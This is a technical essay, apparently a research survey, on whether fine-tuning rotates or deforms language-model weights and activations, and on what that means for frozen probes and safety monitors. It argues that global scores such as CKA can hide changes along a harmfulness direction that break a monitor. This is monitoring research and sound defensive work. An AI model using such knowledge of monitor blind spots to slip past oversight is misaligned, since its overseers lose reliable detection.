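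Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found the same pattern in BERT, an early transformer language model. They deleted principal components from its last layer, smallest first, and tracked the accuracy of a probe for sentence sentiment. For each measure, they compared the distance between the original and reduced representations with a baseline, the distance between two BERT models trained from different random seeds. The CKA distance didn't exceed the baseline until 97% of the components were gone, when the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). The Procrustes distance exceeded it with about 85% gone and accuracy at 70%, and PWCCA, a weighted form of CCA, with about 55% gone and accuracy at 75%.

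CCA, by contrast, gives every direction equal weight, however little the activations vary along it. Noise in hundreds of unimportant directions can outweigh a real change in a few important ones. Measured by PWCCA distance, the seventh layer of a BERT model was farther from the seventh layer of another BERT model that differed only in its random seed than from any other layer of its own model.

A near-perfect global similarity score is therefore only weak evidence that a monitor will still work. If activations vary little along the harmfulness direction, the only reliable check is to measure the change along that direction.

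### Too few texts make unrelated activations match

In thousands of dimensions, random vectors are almost perpendicular and almost equal in length. A hundred random activations therefore form nearly the same shape as any other hundred, and some rotation will closely align the two sets.

Procrustes and CKA can make unrelated representations look similar when there are far fewer texts than dimensions. For two unrelated Gaussian clouds of n texts in p dimensions, each with the same spread in every direction, the expected CKA is roughly p/(n + p). If n is much smaller than p, the Procrustes residual after the best rotation is roughly √(n/2p). With 100 texts and 4,096 dimensions, CKA is 0.98 and the residual is only 11%. A general linear map would match the clouds exactly. On held-out texts, the fitted rotation leaves a distance of about 141% of the cloud's size, which is no better than using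 no map.

CKA falls slowly as texts are added, from 0.80 with 1,000 texts to 0.29 with 10,000 and 0.04 with 100,000. Real activations have unequal variances, so their baselines will differ from these figures.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that CKA between unrelated representations grows with the ratio of dimensions to texts, as does Procrustes similarity. This affects neighbour-based scores much less. Among n texts, two unrelated representations are expected to share k/(n − 1) of a text's k nearest neighbours, whatever their width, which is 1% for ten neighbours and 1,000 texts. Picking the best match among many pairs of layers inflates scores further, because the highest of many chance values is larger than a typical one.

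Their remedy is to shuffle the rows of Y, so that each text is paired with the wrong activation, and to recompute the score many times. If shuffled pairings often score as high as the real one, the real score counts as zero. Higher scores are rescaled so that a perfect match remains 1. If a study reports the best score across pairs of layers, it must also take the best score across those pairs for each shuffle. Gröger and colleagues used this method to test the claim that neural networks' representations become more similar as the networks grow. The trend largely disappeared for global measures such as CKA, but the agreement between neighbours remained.

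Shuffling tests whether two representations are related at all, which is hardly in doubt for a model and its fine-tuned version. The more serious risk in that comparison is that the fitted rotation absorbs real change. Suppose an update adds independent noise half as large as the activations. The true residual is 50%, but with 100 texts and 4,096 dimensions, the residual after fitting the rotation is about 13%. Billa also used fewer texts (290) than dimensions (at least 768). This may matter little for Billa's aim of comparing the layers of one model, but it makes the absolute distances hard to interpret.

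Testing on held-out texts reveals this error but can introduce another. A rotation in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million free parameters, and a general linear map has 16.8 million. With too few texts, the linear map may do worse than the rotation on held-out texts because it overfits, and a reader could wrongly conclude that there was no linear distortion. Repeating the comparison with more texts shows whether the ranking of the maps is stable. Reducing the activations to their leading principal components also limits overfitting, but it discards low-variance directions that may carry a safety signal.

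### The same change, different numbers

Published Procrustes figures are not directly comparable because studies normalise differently. If an update doubles every activation, the residual used by Huang and colleagues is 1, while Billa's shape metric is 0. Tripling the vertical axis in the example gives a residual of 1.75 and a shape metric of 0.32. Ding and colleagues normalise as Billa does but report the squared distance, which is 0.105 for the tripled axis.

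Centring, or subtracting the means, removes any shift common to all texts, even one that breaks a monitor's threshold. When only the harmful class moves, centring spreads the movement over both classes. In the last row, each class then appears to have moved half as far as the harmful class did, and the error falls from 9.5% to 4.8%.

The choice of texts affects the result at least as much. If one text in a hundred is harmful, the same movement of the harmful mean produces an error of only 0.2%, and with no harmful texts the error is zero. Researchers also choose which tokens to compare. Billa averaged the activations over all the tokens in a text, but a monitor may read only the last token before the answer. A change confined to that token would barely affect the average over a long text.

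### Do the scores track behaviour?

Kornblith and colleagues tested similarity measures on ten image classifiers that had the same design but were trained from different random starting points. For each layer, they used each measure to find the most similar layer in the other networks. With CKA, this was the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% to 15.1% for the variants of CCA. This result helped make CKA the standard choice.

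This result carries over poorly to the residual stream. The same paper's appendix repeats the test on transformers trained to translate, using 75,804 tokens. All the measures did reasonably well at most positions, but on activations taken just after the residual addition, CCA found the right layer 95.2% of the time, compared with 73.6% for linear CKA. Matching layers across independently trained networks is also a different problem from detecting what fine-tuning changed within one.

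Ding and colleagues computed each model's distance from the best performer in a set and checked whether larger distances went with larger differences in the accuracy of models or probes. One set was 100 copies of BERT, fine-tuned on the same task with different random seeds. Their accuracy on a test of misleading sentence pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The rank correlation between distance and accuracy difference was 0.57 for PWCCA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA, even though the distances were computed from activations on ordinary sentences. When the models also differed in their pre-training seeds, no measure's correlation exceeded 0.25. Procrustes had a slightly higher average correlation than the other measures across all the language tests.

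A year later, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, showed that CKA can also fall when nothing relevant has changed. They analysed what happens when part of the data moves a distance c in one direction while the rest stays put. As c grows, CKA approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖mean of the unmoved points‖² / (mean of ‖x‖²) · √D

where ρ is the unmoved share, up to one half, and D is the effective number of dimensions, (Σλ_i)²/Σλ_i². In the two-dimensional example, moving the harmful cloud straight up sends CKA towards 0.24, while every score of the frozen probe stays the same. Davari and colleagues ran a similar test on 10,000 activations from an image classifier. CKA dropped to almost zero, although one linear classifier still sorted both versions with over 90% accuracy. Moving a single point far enough also caused a large drop.

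Davari and colleagues then retrained the classifier to produce whatever CKA values they wanted. Its accuracy was 85.9% originally, 85.5% after they raised the similarity between all its layers, and 85.4% after they lowered it. They add that such changes may not arise in many applications, and they recommend using several measures together. For safety monitors, though, movement of one class is realistic, since Cao and colleagues found it in fine-tuned chat models.

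Huang and colleagues compared current language models' activations on general-purpose test questions before and after fine-tuning, in 20 checkpoints and at eight places in the network. They then related each measure's scores to how much general ability each model had lost. The correlation with forgetting was 0.71 for the Procrustes residual, 0.49 for Gram distortion and −0.76 for CKA. The rank correlations were 0.57, 0.36 and −0.71. One fine-tuning method, PiSSA, produced both the most distortion and the most forgetting, which may explain part of the gap between the two sets of correlations. CKA had the strongest correlation with forgetting, the reverse of its ranking in Ding and colleagues' fine-tuning test. These correlations concern the loss of general abilities, not the accuracy of frozen probes.

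## Does fine-tuning rotate the weights?

Researchers can also compare two checkpoints by their weights, so the result doesn't depend on a choice of input texts. Several papers report that fine-tuning mostly rotates weight matrices. If the activations rotated along with them, one orthogonal map per layer would make every probe on that layer work again.

### What the singular value decomposition separates

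Every matrix W has a singular value decomposition (SVD):

W = U Σ Vᵀ, or equivalently W x = Σ_i σ_i (v_i · x) u_i

The columns v_i of V are perpendicular unit vectors in the input space, and the columns u_i of U are perpendicular unit vectors in the output space. The diagonal entries of Σ are the singular values σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ … ≥ 0. For each i, the matrix multiplies the input's component along v_i by σ_i and outputs the result along u_i.

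When fine-tuning turns a weight matrix's singular vectors but barely changes its singular values, researchers call this a rotation of the weights.

### The strongest evidence for rotation

In *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, He and Cao (2026) compared four base models, three from Alibaba's open Qwen family and one Llama model, with fine-tuned versions of them. Some were instruction-tuned models, trained to follow requests, and others were reasoning models, trained on long worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. For each weight matrix, He and Cao divided the fine-tuned model's singular values by the base model's. The table gives the average ratio for the largest 90% of singular values, as a range across types of matrix, and lists the attention output projection of the reasoning models separately. As a control, He and Cao compared two of the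 base models with another base model of the same architecture.

| Base model | Instruction-tuned | Reasoning, other matrices | Reasoning, output projection | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.90–0.91 | 0.95–0.97 | 1.36 | 0.63–0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.90–0.91 | 0.97–0.98 | 1.38 | 0.63–0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.41 | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.40 | – |

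Within each type of matrix, the standard deviation of the ratios is below 0.02 for every fine-tuned model, but up to 0.17 for the control. "Near-uniform scaling" is therefore a fair description of each type of matrix. No single scaling factor fits a whole reasoning model, however, because its output projections grow by about 40% while its other matrices stay about the same size.

He and Cao then compared the singular vectors through two matrices:

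Q_U = U_oldᵀ U_new and Q_V = V_oldᵀ V_new

For square matrices, both are always orthogonal, whatever happened in training, because some orthogonal matrix turns any complete set of perpendicular unit vectors into any other. The real finding is that Q_U and Q_V were nearly the same. This gives their model of fine-tuning, with one scaling factor α and one orthogonal matrix Q:

W_new ≈ (U_old Q)(α Σ_old)(V_old Q)ᵀ

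They scored the match as ‖Q_Uᵀ Q_V − I‖_F / n, where n is the number of singular vectors. All the fine-tuned models scored low, but dividing by n makes almost any score look low. For a random rotation, the squared norm is about 2n, so the score is about √(2/n), or 0.022 when n = 4,096. No orthogonal matrix of that size can score above 0.031. The scores are therefore informative only when compared with the control, which scored clearly higher than the fine-tuned models.

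The control for the smallest model was Qwen2.5-1.5B. He and Cao say only that it differs in pretraining data, so it is unclear whether the two models share a starting point. It also differs from the base model far more than a fine-tuned model does. A better control would be the base weights plus random noise equal in size to the real update.

### A tiny update can turn singular vectors a long way

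Take a matrix with two almost equal singular values, and a small update to it:

W = [1.001, 0; 0, 0.999] → W′ = [1, 0.001; 0.001, 1]

The singular values of W′ are still exactly 1.001 and 0.999, but its left and right singular vectors have both turned by 45 degrees. This fits He and Cao's formula exactly, with α = 1 and Q a 45-degree rotation. Yet the matrix has changed by only 0.14% of its norm, and the output for any input moves by at most about 0.14% of the input's length.

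The match between the two sides is no coincidence. Let ΔW be a small update, and write P_ij = u_i · ΔW v_j. The update tilts u_j towards u_i by some amount a_ij, and v_j towards v_i by b_ij. To first order,

(a_ij + b_ij)/2 = (P_ij + P_ji) / (2(σ_j − σ_i))

a_ij − b_ij = (P_ij − P_ji) / (σ_j + σ_i)

The rotation that the left and right singular vectors share is divided by the gap between the singular values, so it becomes large when those values are nearly equal. The difference between the left and right rotations is divided by the sum of the values, so it stays small unless both are close to zero. A random update would therefore also turn the left and right vectors together. He and Cao saw a weak match between the two rotations even when comparing their two base models. They also found that the vectors with the largest singular values, which tend to be furthest apart, turned the least.

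Wedin's theorem guarantees that a matrix's leading singular vectors turn only a little if the update is small relative to the gap between their singular values and the next largest one. In real models, these gaps are small compared with the updates. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, checked a condition of this kind in 9,840 scans of LoRA-updated matrices, and it never held.

Stable singular values are also expected from any small update, because no singular value can change by more than the update's largest singular value. Almost every direction in which a matrix can change also counts as a rotation in this sense. To first order, only the diagonal entries P_ii change the singular values. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, P has 4,096 diagonal entries and nearly 16.8 million off-diagonal entries, which rotate the singular vectors.

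Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, split updates from twelve training pipelines into a diagonal part, an off-diagonal part that they call rotation, and, for rectangular matrices only, a part outside the span of the old singular vectors. The cosine between the old and new lists of singular values exceeded 0.9999 in every case, though scaling all the values equally would not change the cosine. They then deleted the diagonal part of each update and retested the models on mathematics. For 24 of the 25 updates that had improved the scores, scores fell by at most 4.3 points. But the diagonal part was usually tiny, and in those cases deleting a random part of the update of the same size lowered scores no more than noise would.

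The exception was the smallest reasoning model in He and Cao's study, made by distilling DeepSeek-R1 into Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Without the diagonal part, its score fell by 20.3 points. The model kept changing its approach instead of answering, and it wrote "Wait" an average of 172 times per answer, up from 46. Deleting the diagonal part also removes the 36% growth of the output projections, which may explain some of the damage.

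### What the swapping experiments test

He and Cao tested their formula by replacing the singular values of each fine-tuned matrix with rescaled ones from the base model. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 85.1% on grade-school mathematics problems before the replacement and 85.6% after it. With singular values from the control model, it scored zero. So fine-tuning preserves the relative sizes of the singular values.

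They also replaced the right singular vectors in the fine-tuned attention matrices with the base model's, keeping the fine-tuned left ones. Every model's score fell to zero. When they rotated the base vectors by Q_U before inserting them, one model's score recovered to 84.5%. They conclude that the shared rotation encodes the core of what the model learned in fine-tuning.

But the collapse would also happen after a trivial update. In the two-by-two example, W and W′ are almost identical, yet combining the new left vectors with the old right ones gives a matrix that turns every input by 45 degrees. Singular vectors also have arbitrary signs. Flipping both u_i and v_i leaves the matrix unchanged, but mixing vectors from two separate decompositions can flip just one of them. The experiment shows that left and right singular vectors have to match, which is true of any matrix.

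In a related test, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025, *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on a card game, then restored the old singular vectors while keeping the new singular values. Restoring the vectors for the top 20% of singular values, or those in the first quarter of the layers, recovered 70% to 80% of the models' performance on a changed version of the rules. But if the singular values have hardly changed, restoring all the old vectors amounts to restoring the old matrix. The test therefore shows where the harmful part of the update is, but not that the update was a rotation.

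### Rotated weights do not mean rotated activations

Suppose He and Cao's formula held exactly, with α = 1. Then

W_new = U Q Σ Qᵀ Vᵀ

If Q mixes only vectors with equal singular values, it commutes with Σ and cancels, so W_new = W and the activations don't change. If Q mixes vectors with different singular values, the matrix changes, but its outputs do not just rotate. For example, if W = [3, 0; 0, 1] and Q is a 90-degree rotation, then W_new = [1, 0; 0, 3]. Two inputs that differ by 1 horizontally give outputs 3 apart under W but 1 apart under W_new. For inputs that differ by 1 vertically, the distance between outputs grows from 1 to 3. Rotations preserve distances, so no rotation maps the old outputs to the new ones, even though the singular values are the same.

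A change of weights rotates a matrix's outputs, for all inputs, only if

W_newᵀ W_new = Wᵀ W

This requires the left singular vectors to turn while the singular values and the right singular vectors stay fixed, although right singular vectors with equal singular values may change. Rotating the left and right singular vectors together is different because it distorts distances if it changes the weights at all.

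Even if fine-tuning rotates a matrix's outputs, that does not by itself rotate the residual stream. The layer's output f(h) joins the stream h, which bypasses the layer. Rotating the output by R changes the sum from h + f(h) to h + R f(h), which is generally not a rotation of the original sum.

### Do optimisers prefer rotations?

Jin and colleagues offer a reason why training might favour rotation. Suppose a model applies two matrices in sequence, W_2 W_1 x. The first can rotate its output and the second can undo the rotation:

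W_1′ = R W_1 and W_2′ = W_2 Rᵀ, so W_2′ W_1′ = W_2 W_1

The paper's appendix puts the rotations on the outer sides of this product, where they don't cancel, but its sample code uses the correct order. Jin and colleagues argue that the optimiser drifts along such rotations because they leave the loss unchanged and are easier to make than changes to the singular values.

A rotation step of size η and a change of size η in the singular values both change the weights by a squared distance of order η². Jin and colleagues wrongly put the second at order η. Their claim about the loss holds, but it undercuts their conclusion. If the loss is constant along a rotation, the gradient has no component in that direction. Weight decay, which penalises the sum of squared weights, doesn't cause rotation either, because rotation leaves that sum unchanged. An optimiser such as Adam, which rescales each weight's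 step separately, may still drift that way, but the argument doesn't explain why an optimiser would favour rotations.

A transformer also offers few places for them to cancel:

- The value and output matrices of one attention head form a suitable pair. Between them the head only takes weighted averages over tokens, and a rotation passes through an average unchanged. It cannot mix different heads, because each head averages with its own weights.
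- The query and key matrices interact through dot products, which survive a rotation of both. Most current models, however, also turn pairs of coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position, and in general only rotations within those pairs still cancel.
- Jin and colleagues also name the MLP's up and down projections. In Llama and Qwen models, the MLP multiplies the up projection's output, coordinate by coordinate, by a gate before the down projection reads it. A general rotation does not survive that step.

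The rotations that do cancel stay inside a module and leave its output unchanged, so they don't affect a probe on the residual stream. Because of the skip connections, rotating the stream itself without changing the model's answers requires the same rotation throughout the network, as in QuaRot. The normalisation steps also multiply each coordinate by its own learned factor, which QuaRot has to merge into the neighbouring weights first. Nothing in the loss pushes training towards such a coordinated change.

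### How much do the leading directions turn?

Comparing singular vectors one by one is unreliable because two vectors with nearly equal singular values can swap order after a single training step. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) therefore recommends comparing whole subspaces, using the principal angles from the previous section.

Subspace measurements also need a chance baseline. Jin and colleagues report that the angles for the first layer's up projection start at 25 to 30 degrees and rise smoothly to 90. The curve is the same after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and they interpret it as a rotation common to both. But the columns of a matrix of that shape in their Llama model span 4,096 of 14,336 dimensions, and two random subspaces of that size also have angles from about 25 to 90 degrees. The curve may therefore reflect a fault in the comparison.

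Other work does find a difference between the two kinds of training. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer rotated the leading singular subspaces less than supervised fine-tuning did. *ISO* (2026) shows the same contrast for individual singular vectors but, because of the near-ties, does not count it as formal evidence. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports the contrast for activations. The size of the update may be part of the reason. In pipelines that ran supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, Qi and colleagues found that the reinforcement learning update was only 0.4% to 17% as large as the total update.

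### LoRA can add new directions

The rotation picture fits LoRA least well. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) checked the ten strongest singular vectors of each fine-tuned matrix for intruder dimensions, which are singular vectors whose cosine similarity with every original singular vector is below a chosen threshold. They found many in LoRA models and almost none in fully fine-tuned models. In LLaMA2-7B, intruders appeared at LoRA ranks up to 256, but not at rank 2,048 in a model trained on mathematics.

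An intruder is still a combination of the old singular vectors, since they span the space, but it spreads over so many of them that it resembles none. If the largest singular values are well separated, near-ties between singular values would not alone produce an intruder among the corresponding vectors. LoRA produces one by concentrating its update. A strong component θ u vᵀ maps the part of the input along v to an output along u, and neither u nor v has to resemble an old singular vector.

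Xie and Alanwar calculated how strong such a component must be to become an intruder. The threshold depends on the old matrix's singular values, and the calculation assumes that u and v point in random directions. In 82% of the matrices, the predicted threshold was within a factor of two of the strength at which an intruder appeared. At rank 256, intruders appeared in 91% of Mistral's matrices, 8% to 17% of Qwen's and Llama's, and none of OLMo-2's. Halving the learning rate for Mistral cut the share of matrices above their threshold from 91% to 27%.

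Full fine-tuning spread its update over roughly 350 to 390 directions in the two models tested, so the update's strongest component typically reached less than 1% of the threshold. This supports Shuttleworth and colleagues' finding, but it shows only that no single new direction dominates, not that full fine-tuning is a rotation.

Intruders also affect behaviour. When Shuttleworth and colleagues scaled down the intruders' singular values, the models recovered much of their ability to predict the original training text and lost little performance on the new task. An intruder in a matrix that writes to the residual stream moves activations along u, by an amount that depends on the input's component along v. This stretches or shears the activations and changes the scores of any probe whose direction has a component along u.

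### Training methods that control rotation

Orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT) makes rotation the only change allowed. It freezes the old matrix and trains an orthogonal matrix R that multiplies it, usually on the input side:

W′ = W R, with R = (I + S)(I − S)⁻¹ and Sᵀ = −S

Training adjusts S, and the formula, known as the Cayley transform, keeps R orthogonal. To save parameters, implementations often build R from small blocks along the diagonal. Each row of W holds one neuron's input weights. The lengths of the rows and the angles between them stay the same because W′W′ᵀ = W R Rᵀ Wᵀ = W Wᵀ. The singular values and left singular vectors also stay fixed, and only the right singular vectors rotate.

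This is the opposite of what a rotation of the outputs requires. With W = [3, 0; 0, 1] and a 90-degree R, the distance between the outputs for two inputs one unit apart horizontally again shrinks from 3 to 1. OFT therefore guarantees that the angles between neurons' weights stay the same, but not the distances between activations, which researchers have to measure separately.

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) takes the contrary approach, despite the similar name, and discourages rotation of the dominant directions. It lets all weights train but adds a penalty to the loss for each selected matrix:

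λ ‖U_kᵀ (W − W_old) V_k‖_F²

U_k and V_k hold the old matrix's top k singular vectors, with k = 768 by default. The rationale is that changes along these directions do the most damage to existing abilities. In the first attention layer, a block with 5% of the entries accounted for about 20% of the squared gradient, a rough measure of how sensitive the loss is to changes in the weights.

The penalty applies when the top k directions mix with each other or their singular values change. It does not apply to the entries that connect these directions with the remaining ones, which to first order are what tilt the top subspace as a whole. The leading subspaces of up to 512 directions still turned less than under ordinary fine-tuning. Performance improved modestly. When Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was fine-tuned on mathematics, its average on general tests fell from 47.3 to 41.1 without the penalty and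 to 42.8 with it. The penalised version also scored about one point higher on mathematics.

Both methods can be said to preserve the pretrained structure, but in different senses. The penalty strongly discourages turning the strongest input directions by 90 degrees, which OFT allows, but it lets the weakest singular values change, which OFT does not. On most test sets, the average activations also stayed closer to the base model's under the penalised method, though this measures only how far they moved.

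## Does fine-tuning rotate the activations or deform them?

Comparing weights can't show whether fine-tuning rotates the activations or deforms them, because a matrix can keep its singular values and still change the distances between its outputs. Researchers have to compare the activations themselves. Their measurements suggest that ordinary fine-tuning mostly preserves the dominant structure of the activations, at least until the last layers. It is less clear how much of the remaining change is rotation and how much is deformation, partly because the most detailed comparison doesn't report the figures needed to separate them.

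### How much the best rotation leaves unmatched

Huang and colleagues made that comparison in *PEFT-Arena*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics or medicine, then ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same general-purpose questions testing instruction following, factual knowledge and reasoning. For their activation analysis, they used 20 supervised checkpoints and recorded the Procrustes residual at eight places in the network: the outputs of the query, key and value projections and of the MLP's down projection, each in layers 9 and 18.

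The methods include full fine-tuning, orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT), LoRA and two LoRA variants, PiSSA and MiLoRA. PiSSA starts its adapter from the strongest singular directions of the old weight matrix, and MiLoRA starts from the weakest. The table gives each method's averages at the down projection of layer 18. A squared residual is a share of the old activations' variance, and the fourth column gives the range of that share over all eight places. Forgetting is the drop in the general test score, in percentage points.

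| Method | Procrustes residual | Variance unmatched | Range over eight places | CKA | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFT | 0.128 | 1.6% | 0.5–3.0% | 0.93 | 7.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.164 | 2.7% | 1.4–4.5% | 0.87 | 17.3 |
| MiLoRA | 0.164 | 2.7% | 1.4–4.5% | 0.87 | 16.4 |
| LoRA | 0.181 | 3.3% | 1.5–5.0% | 0.86 | 16.0 |
| PiSSA | 0.438 | 19% | 19–44% | 0.44 | 34.6 |

Every method except PiSSA left at most about 5% of the variance unmatched, even though most of these models had lost a good deal of general ability. The PiSSA result is a poor guide to normal fine-tuning, because Llama's mathematics score fell from 27.8% to 0.7% after PiSSA training on mathematics. Huang and colleagues used one learning rate for all the adapter methods, and it may have been too high for PiSSA.

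The comparison also slightly favors OFT. Its forgetting figure of 7.8 equals the average of three checkpoints in the paper's detailed results, excluding the Llama model trained on mathematics with OFT. Including that model raises the average to 8.9. The other methods' figures are averages of four checkpoints, two from each base model. If the geometric averages exclude the same checkpoint, OFT's residual is lower partly because its average includes a smaller share of Llama models, which showed more forgetting under every method.

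Forgetting correlates at 0.71 with the residual and −0.76 with CKA. These correlations use 160 data points, but the points come from only 20 training runs, each measured at eight places. The residual also doesn't fully match the order of forgetting in the middle of the table, where LoRA has a larger residual than full fine-tuning but led to slightly less forgetting.

Which projection appears more distorted depends on the measure. At layer 9, full fine-tuning produced a larger residual in the query projection (0.169) than in the down projection (0.117). Gram distortion, which is based on cosines, was smaller in the query projection (0.029) than in the down projection (0.211). Query outputs may share a large common vector, which would keep the cosines between them close to 1 even if the rest of each output changed.

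### The figures that would separate rotation from distortion

To interpret a residual of 0.164, we need to know how far the activations had moved before the alignment. If they had moved by 0.17, the rotation removed almost none of the displacement, but if they had moved by 1.0, it removed most of it. Huang and colleagues list the displacement before alignment, or "raw residual", and the "Procrustes improvement" among their secondary diagnostics, but their tables give neither.

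The closest published figure describes a single weight matrix. Huang and colleagues fed the original model's inputs h to the down projection of layer 18 and measured how far the matrix's own update ΔW moved its outputs:

E‖ΔW h‖² / E‖W_old h‖²

The average was 0.12% for full fine-tuning and for LoRA, 0.78% for OFT and 8.9% for PiSSA. Taking square roots shows that the update moved the outputs by 3.4% of their size under full fine-tuning, 8.8% under OFT and 30% under PiSSA. If this movement were entirely a rotation through one common angle, that angle would be about 2 degrees for full fine-tuning, 5 for OFT and 17 for PiSSA.

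For full fine-tuning, 0.12% is far below the 2.7% that the rotation left unmatched at the same place. Most of the change there probably came from earlier layers, whose updates had already altered the inputs to this matrix. Centring may account for part of the gap, since the Procrustes residual excludes the mean output and the 0.12% figure includes it.

OFT's update moved the outputs further than full fine-tuning did, yet left less distortion. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that OFT shifts activations while preserving their relative positions. That is plausible, but the two averages cover different sets of OFT checkpoints. OFT also rotates a matrix's inputs, which does not generally rotate its outputs. A table of raw displacements would test their interpretation directly.

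The residuals may also be too low. Down-projection outputs have 3,584 dimensions in Qwen2.5-7B and 3,072 in Llama-3.2-3B, and a rotation fitted in that many dimensions can absorb real changes unless the sample has far more token activations than dimensions. Huang and colleagues don't state how many token activations they used or describe a test on held-out ones.

Many probes read the residual stream, which is not one of the eight places Huang and colleagues measured. If an MLP's output has a tenth of the stream's norm, a 16% change in that output moves the stream by only 1.6%, but such changes accumulate over dozens of layers. Huang and colleagues also used no safety data, so their figures cannot show a change that affects only harmful requests.

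### The change grows towards the output

How much fine-tuning changes the activations depends heavily on the layer. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared the published base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo 2, a family of open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. The average activation moved by less than 1 unit in most layers but by more than 12 at the end.

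Zhao and colleagues introduce CKA as a way to tell whether fine-tuning rotates the representation or restructures it. CKA can detect restructuring, but it can't distinguish a rotation from no change, because both score 1. They also used only 1,000 texts, each averaged into one activation vector, while giving 4,096 as a typical number of dimensions. With that few samples and that many dimensions, two unrelated Gaussian clouds would have a CKA of about 0.80. The drop in CKA near the output is probably real, since the sample is the same at every layer, but a score of 0.98 is weaker evidence of similarity than it appears.

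Billa found the same pattern much more widely, in 240 training runs on 15 models, including recurrent and state-space models as well as transformers. Change increased towards the output in 189 of the 190 runs that used ordinary optimisers. How much of it was concentrated near the output depended on the architecture. Measured by CKA, the last of seven depths accounted for 41% of the total change in BERT-base, 47% in Pythia and 98% in GPT-2. CKA may exaggerate the contrast, because a few very large coordinates in the earlier layers can hide changes in all the others.

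Later layers might change more just because the optimiser updates them more. To check, Billa rescaled every update so that each layer's weights moved by 0.1% of their norm at each step. Change still grew with depth in 10 of 12 cases in small models that run attention and the MLP one after the other, but clearly did so in only 2 of 8 cases in small models that run them in parallel. At 1.3 to 1.4 billion parameters, the pattern held for both designs, though Billa tested only one model of each. Unequal updates therefore explain only part of the depth profile.

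Billa used the same 290 texts for every model, which leaves wider models less room to show any change. After the best rotation, two unrelated Gaussian clouds of 290 points would be about 0.4 apart in 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest models, but only about 0.2 apart in 4,096, the width of the largest. The similar slopes that Billa reports for OPT models of very different sizes could therefore be partly an artefact of the fixed sample size. Billa also did not include instruction tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback, which a deployed chat model is likely to get.

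Raw displacements are available for one small model, Gemma 3 1B. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, trained it separately on four tasks and compared each token's activation before and after. After 2,000 examples of a sentence-reasoning task, the average cosine similarity was 0.996 at layer 7 of 26, 0.992 at layer 13 and 0.960 at layer 22. If the activations' lengths did not change, those cosines correspond to displacements of roughly 9%, 13% and 28% of that length. Training on refusals of harmful requests moved the activations less, with a cosine of 0.980 at layer 22.

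These displacements limit how far the activations can have turned, but they are uncentred. Suppose 90% of each activation's squared length came from a vector that all tokens share and fine-tuning did not change. A total cosine of 0.96 would then mean a cosine of only 0.6 for the part that distinguishes one token from another, which is the part a probe depends on entirely.

Chopra also analysed how the change varied from token to token. At layer 7, a single direction accounted for 68% to 89% of this variation, depending on the task. By layer 22, the leading direction accounted for 17% to 33%. A small rotation can produce nearly the same change along one direction as a stretch or a shear, so this pattern doesn't prove that either occurred. When activations vary far more along one axis than along the others, turning that axis slightly moves every point in almost the same direction, by an amount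 proportional to its position on the axis.

### What earlier work on BERT found

Researchers studying BERT first observed that later layers change more during fine-tuning. Billa credits this observation to Merchant and colleagues (2020). Zhou and Srikumar (2022) extended that work by asking what changes as well as where. Mosbach and colleagues (2020) found that fine-tuning removed some linguistic information that probes could previously read.

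In *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space*, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021) fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model trained on more data, to judge how alike two sentences are. They then scored how evenly the activations spread over their principal directions, from near 0 for a very elongated cloud to 1 for an even one. After centring, the score rose about sixtyfold in BERT and fell about fourteenfold in RoBERTa. A rotation leaves this score unchanged, so rotation alone can't explain these changes. They don't prove a distortion on their own, though, because a change of overall scale can also affect the score.

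Fine-tuning also changed the role of the most elongated directions. Deleting the top 12 of the 768 directions raised the original BERT's correlation with human judgements from 0.54 to 0.69, because those directions had mostly carried irrelevant information. In the fine-tuned model, the same deletion lowered the correlation from 0.84 to 0.82, while deleting the 700 weakest directions lowered it only to 0.83. Fine-tuning had concentrated the information about the task in the few strongest directions, which is a change of shape. But this was a narrow task that BERT did badly before fine-tuning, and the results may not apply to a chat model that receives a modest update.

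### Dictionaries trained on the old model still work

Sparse autoencoders provide a different kind of evidence. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

z = TopK(W_enc (x − b) + c)
x̂ = W_dec z + b

The encoder W_enc gives every feature a score, TopK keeps the highest scores and sets the others to zero, and the decoder W_dec adds up the corresponding directions. Many features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as Python code or legal disclaimers.

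Each row of the encoder works like a linear probe, so running an old SAE on a fine-tuned model is like testing thousands of frozen probes at once. If fine-tuning had rotated the activations by a large angle, the encoder would read the wrong directions and the reconstruction would fail.

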